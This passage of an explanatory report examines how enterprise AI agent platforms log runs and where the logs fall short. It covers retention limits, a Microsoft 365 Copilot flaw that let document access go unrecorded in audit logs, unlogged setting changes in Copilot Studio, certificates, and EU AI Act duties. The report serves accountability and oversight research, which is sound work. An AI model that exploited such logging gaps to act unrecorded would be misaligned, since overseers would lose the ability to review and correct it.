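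Even with everyone's permission, an auditor may find that no single company has all the information about an agent. Breeze uses OpenAI's models, HubSpot supplies the software around them, and the shop writes the instructions and connects the data. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributes. HubSpot can't anticipate every way a business might use its agents, and the shop has no way to inspect how the model works.

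To reconstruct the refused refund, an auditor might need HubSpot's record of the run, the shop's refund policy at the time, and the log of the workflow that sent the rejection. If the agent also used another company's software, the auditor would need that company's record too. Each of these sources could be accurate and still leave out the step where the mistake happened.

### What Salesforce, Microsoft and OpenAI record

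Other large platforms now document their records in more detail. Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio are tools for building business agents, and OpenAI's workspace agents run inside ChatGPT or Slack, the workplace messaging service.

| | Salesforce Agentforce | Microsoft Copilot Studio | OpenAI workspace agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it records** | Inputs, planning decisions, prompts, actions, errors and final output | Audit events, with conversation transcripts stored separately | A trace of every run, plus each agent's settings and changes to them |
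| **By default or by choice** | An administrator may have to turn on data collection | By default, but a business can disable the audit log | Available by default to Enterprise and Edu customers |
| **Who can read it** | Users with the right permissions in the customer's account | Administrators and compliance managers | The customer's administrators, including through compliance software |
| **How long it lasts** | No period in the product announcement | 30 days by default for transcripts | Depends on the customer's plan and settings |

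All three can record far more than an outsider sees. Salesforce's *Your Agents Are Getting More Capable. Is Your Observability Tooling Keeping Up?* describes a turn-by-turn record of a session, including work one agent passes to another. A customer can retrieve a session and send it to other monitoring software, according to Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)*.

Salesforce has made this monitoring free for all Agentforce customers, but they still have to use it. A further feature that records the execution of every action takes about two minutes to turn on, according to Salesforce (2026). In its announcement, the company urges customers who haven't been monitoring their agents closely to start now, so it evidently thinks some businesses pay little attention to the agents they run.

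Summaries of these records can also mislead. Salesforce uses a language model to judge whether a session succeeded, and customers can edit its instructions. Two shops could both report a 95% success rate even if only one counts a refused refund as a success. An outsider would need to see the instructions as well as the rate to know what it measures.

According to Microsoft, an audit event in Copilot Studio includes the time, the user and an identifier for the conversation, but not its text. A separate tool tries to retrieve the text. The system records these events only for users with a Microsoft 365 licence, and it doesn't cover some of the channels where people can talk to an agent. A business can also set a policy of keeping no conversation text.

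Transcripts and audit logs may be kept for different lengths of time. Microsoft says it keeps transcripts for 30 days, which the organization using the agent can extend. For audit logs of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, it lists a default of 180 days. If the same period applies to a Copilot Studio agent, then when a customer complains on day 45, the log might still show that a conversation took place, but nobody could read the conversation.

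Even the people who build an agent may not see all of its activity. When Microsoft introduced an activity history for some Copilot Studio agents in 2025, it was on by default, but each builder could view only their own activity, so someone checking how colleagues used an agent would have needed a different record.

In principle, OpenAI offers the most complete access. Its Compliance API, which lets a company's software retrieve records, provides traces for every run of every workspace agent. These records include requests to connected apps, changes to the agent's memory, and failed runs. This improves on ChatGPT agent, whose compliance logs left out individual actions.

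OpenAI aims to add 99% of events to the log within 30 minutes. That is fast enough for a review the next morning but too slow to stop a rejection that a workflow sends in seconds. OpenAI describes the log files as immutable, which should make entries harder to alter later but not harder to withhold.

An agent's controls can also depend on where people use it. In Slack, OpenAI's workspace agents generally rely on a shared account or one chosen by the builder, because Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in. A trace may show what the agent did in a connected app, but the agent may not have used the access rights of the person who made the request.

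These documents establish that the vendors offer monitoring. To confirm that it was switched on during a particular run, an outsider would need the customer's settings from that time and a record of any changes since. The vendors' own mistakes show that even those records can be wrong.

### Gaps in the logs

In July 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of a software startup, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could sometimes summarise a document without properly recording the access in the audit log. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw "important", fixed it on 17 August and decided not to notify customers. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Microsoft had known about the flaw for months.

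The flaw could have hidden data theft, but there is no public evidence that it did. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, mentions a security risk but no specific harm. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because an investigator would have used the missing log entries to find them.

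Microsoft's decision not to notify customers also made the gap harder to investigate later. Under the default 180-day retention period, the last log entries from before the fix would have expired in mid-February 2026. A company that learned of the problem after that couldn't compare those entries with other evidence unless it had kept a copy.

Copilot Studio had a different gap at around the same time. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes tests in which researchers changed an agent's settings and waited 24 hours for the log to catch up. Four kinds of change that Microsoft had documented as logged didn't appear:

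- changes to how users must sign in
- sharing the agent with other people
- publishing a new version
- changes to a separate service that can log the agent's conversations

Datadog, which sells security monitoring software, reported this to Microsoft on 2 September 2025. By mid-October, all four were appearing in the log. But in later tests, changes to sign-in and to conversation logging appeared only occasionally or not at all. Microsoft said in March 2026 that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

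The most important gap here is the missing record of changes to conversation logging. An auditor who found no sign that anyone had turned the logging off could not safely conclude that it had stayed on. The tests concerned changes to agents rather than the steps of a run, and they didn't show that anyone had exploited the gap. The researchers could find it only because they had made the changes themselves and knew what the log should contain, so an outsider with a copy of the log would not have noticed anything wrong.

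Some gaps are deliberate and disclosed. In March 2026, Anthropic warned business customers that audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports didn't include activity from Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. It told them not to use Cowork for regulated work if they needed an audit trail. Customers could still track tool activity another way, but Anthropic said this didn't replace audit logging.

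Anthropic has since closed much of this gap. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces a test version that returns a transcript of each session, including prompts, replies and the content of some tool calls. The test version doesn't cover Claude Code on the web or sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. Anthropic now lists Cowork and Claude Code sessions among the records that Enterprise customers can retrieve.

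Two employees at one company could therefore use Claude Code for the same task and leave different records, if one uses the desktop app and the other goes through Amazon's cloud. The company may log the Amazon session another way, but an auditor who treated the Compliance API as a full list of the company's runs would miss it.

Customers can plan around a gap that the vendor announces, for example by keeping regulated work out of Cowork. The two Microsoft gaps were harder to plan around because customers had reason to believe their logs were complete.

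### What public documents leave out

Vendors tend to describe their records more fully than the ways a person can stop or challenge an agent, and the same is true of public writing about agents in general. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reviewed 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and policy frameworks. For each one, they asked how clearly a reader could see certain functions:

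| Function | Clear | Partly clear |
|---|---|---|
| A record of what the agent did | 37 | 23 |
| A pause or check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A check by something independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for someone to challenge an action and get a review | 1 | 28 |

The "partly clear" column is important because most of the documents mentioned something like human review or a way to undo changes but didn't explain it well enough. A document might state that a person reviews risky actions without specifying whether the review happens before or after the action. The timing makes little difference for a refund, because the shop can still pay it later, but it could matter a great deal for a deleted account.

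Shi and DiFranzo counted a check as independent only if a document specified what did the checking, what evidence it used, how it was separate from the agent, or whether it could stop the action. Asking the same model to check its own work didn't automatically count.

One person did the review's main coding, and the paper reports no independent check of those decisions. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents that described agents in some detail, so the sample doesn't represent the industry. Only six were technical documentation. Many of the research papers were about what agents can do, so they wouldn't be expected to cover complaints procedures. Although the review shows that a member of the public could rarely confirm these functions by reading the documents, it therefore can't show how many enterprise platforms lack them.

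The last row of the table matters most to the customer whose refund was refused. To challenge the decision, they would have to know that an agent was involved and identify the run. The shop may have a complete trace of the run, but the customer may have only an email that gives no sign of an agent.

### What a certificate covers

Enterprise vendors often point to certificates and audits when customers ask about safety. Staufer and colleagues found that such standards were more common than published AI safety frameworks. For example, HubSpot lists SOC 2 for Breeze, and the Index's entry for Microsoft's agents lists ISO/IEC 42001.

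In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls, which are the procedures and technical measures it uses to manage risk. Every report covers security, and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

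A Type 2 report could provide useful evidence about monitoring. If the platform has a control for storing traces, the accountant might check whether storage worked on a sample of days. But the report covers only the controls in its scope, which may not include agent monitoring. It also usually lists what the customer must do for the controls to work, such as giving access to the right employees or turning on a log. A platform could have a clean report even if a customer never turned on the log.

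Outsiders may not be able to read a platform's SOC 2 report, because companies normally share these reports only with customers and others who have a business reason to see them. Outsiders can learn little about what the audit covered from a SOC 2 logo on the company's website.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. A certification body checks whether a company has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its performance. The standard also includes controls for monitoring AI systems and recording events while they are in use. But the company defines which of its activities the certificate covers, and it can leave out controls if it justifies why they don't apply. The certificate is evidence that the company has a process for deciding what to log, but it doesn't show that the company logged a particular run.

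Neither kind of audit normally examines every run, and neither replaces the shop's own records. A certificate for HubSpot can't show that the shop monitored its complaints agent.

HubSpot's *Breeze Agents*, a page for customers concerned about security, offers even weaker evidence. It names the same three frameworks for each agent. One is a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The other two cover the risks of language models and come from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice. A company can follow such guidance without anyone outside checking.

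HubSpot also had a security firm try to break into Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results. Microsoft commissions similar tests for Microsoft 365 Copilot but, according to the Index, doesn't publish the findings on its public page and refers readers to a separate portal. These tests can uncover serious weaknesses, including ones that would let an attacker tamper with a log, but they aren't designed to show what happened in a customer's run.

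### What the EU AI Act requires

The law can give some outsiders access that a company would otherwise refuse. The EU AI Act has the most relevant rules, though they apply mainly to "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used for hiring, education, credit decisions and access to public benefits, as well as safety components of certain products.

For high-risk systems, the Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it:

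- **Logging.** The provider must build the system so that it can automatically record events. Provider and deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws require something different.
- **Human oversight.** The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, understand its limits and interrupt it. The deployer must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
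- **Monitoring.** The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it finds a serious incident, it has to inform the provider and the authorities.

The oversight rule also requires providers to help people stay aware of automation bias. But it doesn't require anyone to watch every step of a run, and the right amount of oversight depends on the risk and the setting. A company might comply by having a trained employee review a hiring agent's recommendations before anyone acts on them.

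Default settings might not satisfy the six-month rule. Six months is always slightly longer than 180 days, so a business with a high-risk agent couldn't rely on a 180-day log alone. A 30-day transcript would fall much further short if it contained events the business had to keep.

The shop's complaints agent would probably fall outside these rules, because refund decisions aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An agent that screened job applicants for the same shop would probably be covered, even if it ran on the same platform. The shop might also take on the provider's duties by using a general-purpose agent for screening. Outsiders therefore can't infer much about which rules apply from the platform's name.

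The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under this proposal, an authority might still have to wait about a year before it could enforce the duties on a hiring agent.

Once the duties apply, a national authority can demand any logs of a high-risk system that its provider controls. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities. This should help when control is split between provider and deployer, because an authority can approach both companies, whereas a researcher may not get an answer from either.

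Affected people have narrower rights. Someone subject to certain decisions based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but this doesn't entitle them to see the trace. EU data protection law separately lets people request the personal data a company holds about them. The customer who was refused a refund might get parts of the agent's record this way, but the shop could withhold information about other people and perhaps some trade secrets.

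Journalists and independent researchers have no general right under the Act to inspect a business's agent logs. They can persuade a company to cooperate, or publish evidence that leads an authority to investigate.

### The case for confidentiality and the case for access

Vendors can fairly object that a lack of public information doesn't mean a lack of monitoring. A bank might monitor every step of its agents without telling anyone. Documentation from Salesforce and OpenAI supports this, since a customer who uses every monitoring feature on offer can see far more than an outsider would guess.

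There are also good reasons not to publish traces. A record of the complaints agent might include customers' names, their orders and details of the shop's refund policy that dishonest buyers could exploit. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can also turn into surveillance of workers, and that more recording doesn't by itself help an affected person get a mistake corrected.

These objections are much stronger for the contents of a trace than for basic facts about monitoring. HubSpot explained its agent inbox without revealing any customer's secrets. A platform could also publish the share of its customers' agents that have tracing turned on, or how often people approve an action, without showing anyone a run. These figures would still need checking because they would come from the platform itself, but outsiders would learn much more from them than from a certificate.

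Shi and DiFranzo propose giving different people different views of the same record. In the refund case, an auditor might see which permissions the agent had, which version of the refund policy applied and who approved the decision. The customer would see only the action that affected them, the company responsible and how to challenge the action. Both views would carry the same identifier, so the customer's complaint could be matched to the auditor's evidence.

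This would answer much of the privacy objection and give the customer a way to start. But it wouldn't force the shop to create a record for every run, and whoever prepared the customer's view could leave out something important. An auditor would therefore also need access to the underlying records for at least some runs.

The technology to audit enterprise platforms largely exists. If a business using OpenAI's workspace agents gave an auditor access to its Compliance API, the auditor could draw a random sample of runs, which outsiders can't do, and check whether each trace included the expected approvals.

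The auditor could look for runs missing from the complaints agent's list by comparing the number of rejections in the shop's email system with the number of "no refund" answers in its agent records. The auditor would need access to both the email system and the agent platform, which only the shop or an authority with legal powers could grant.
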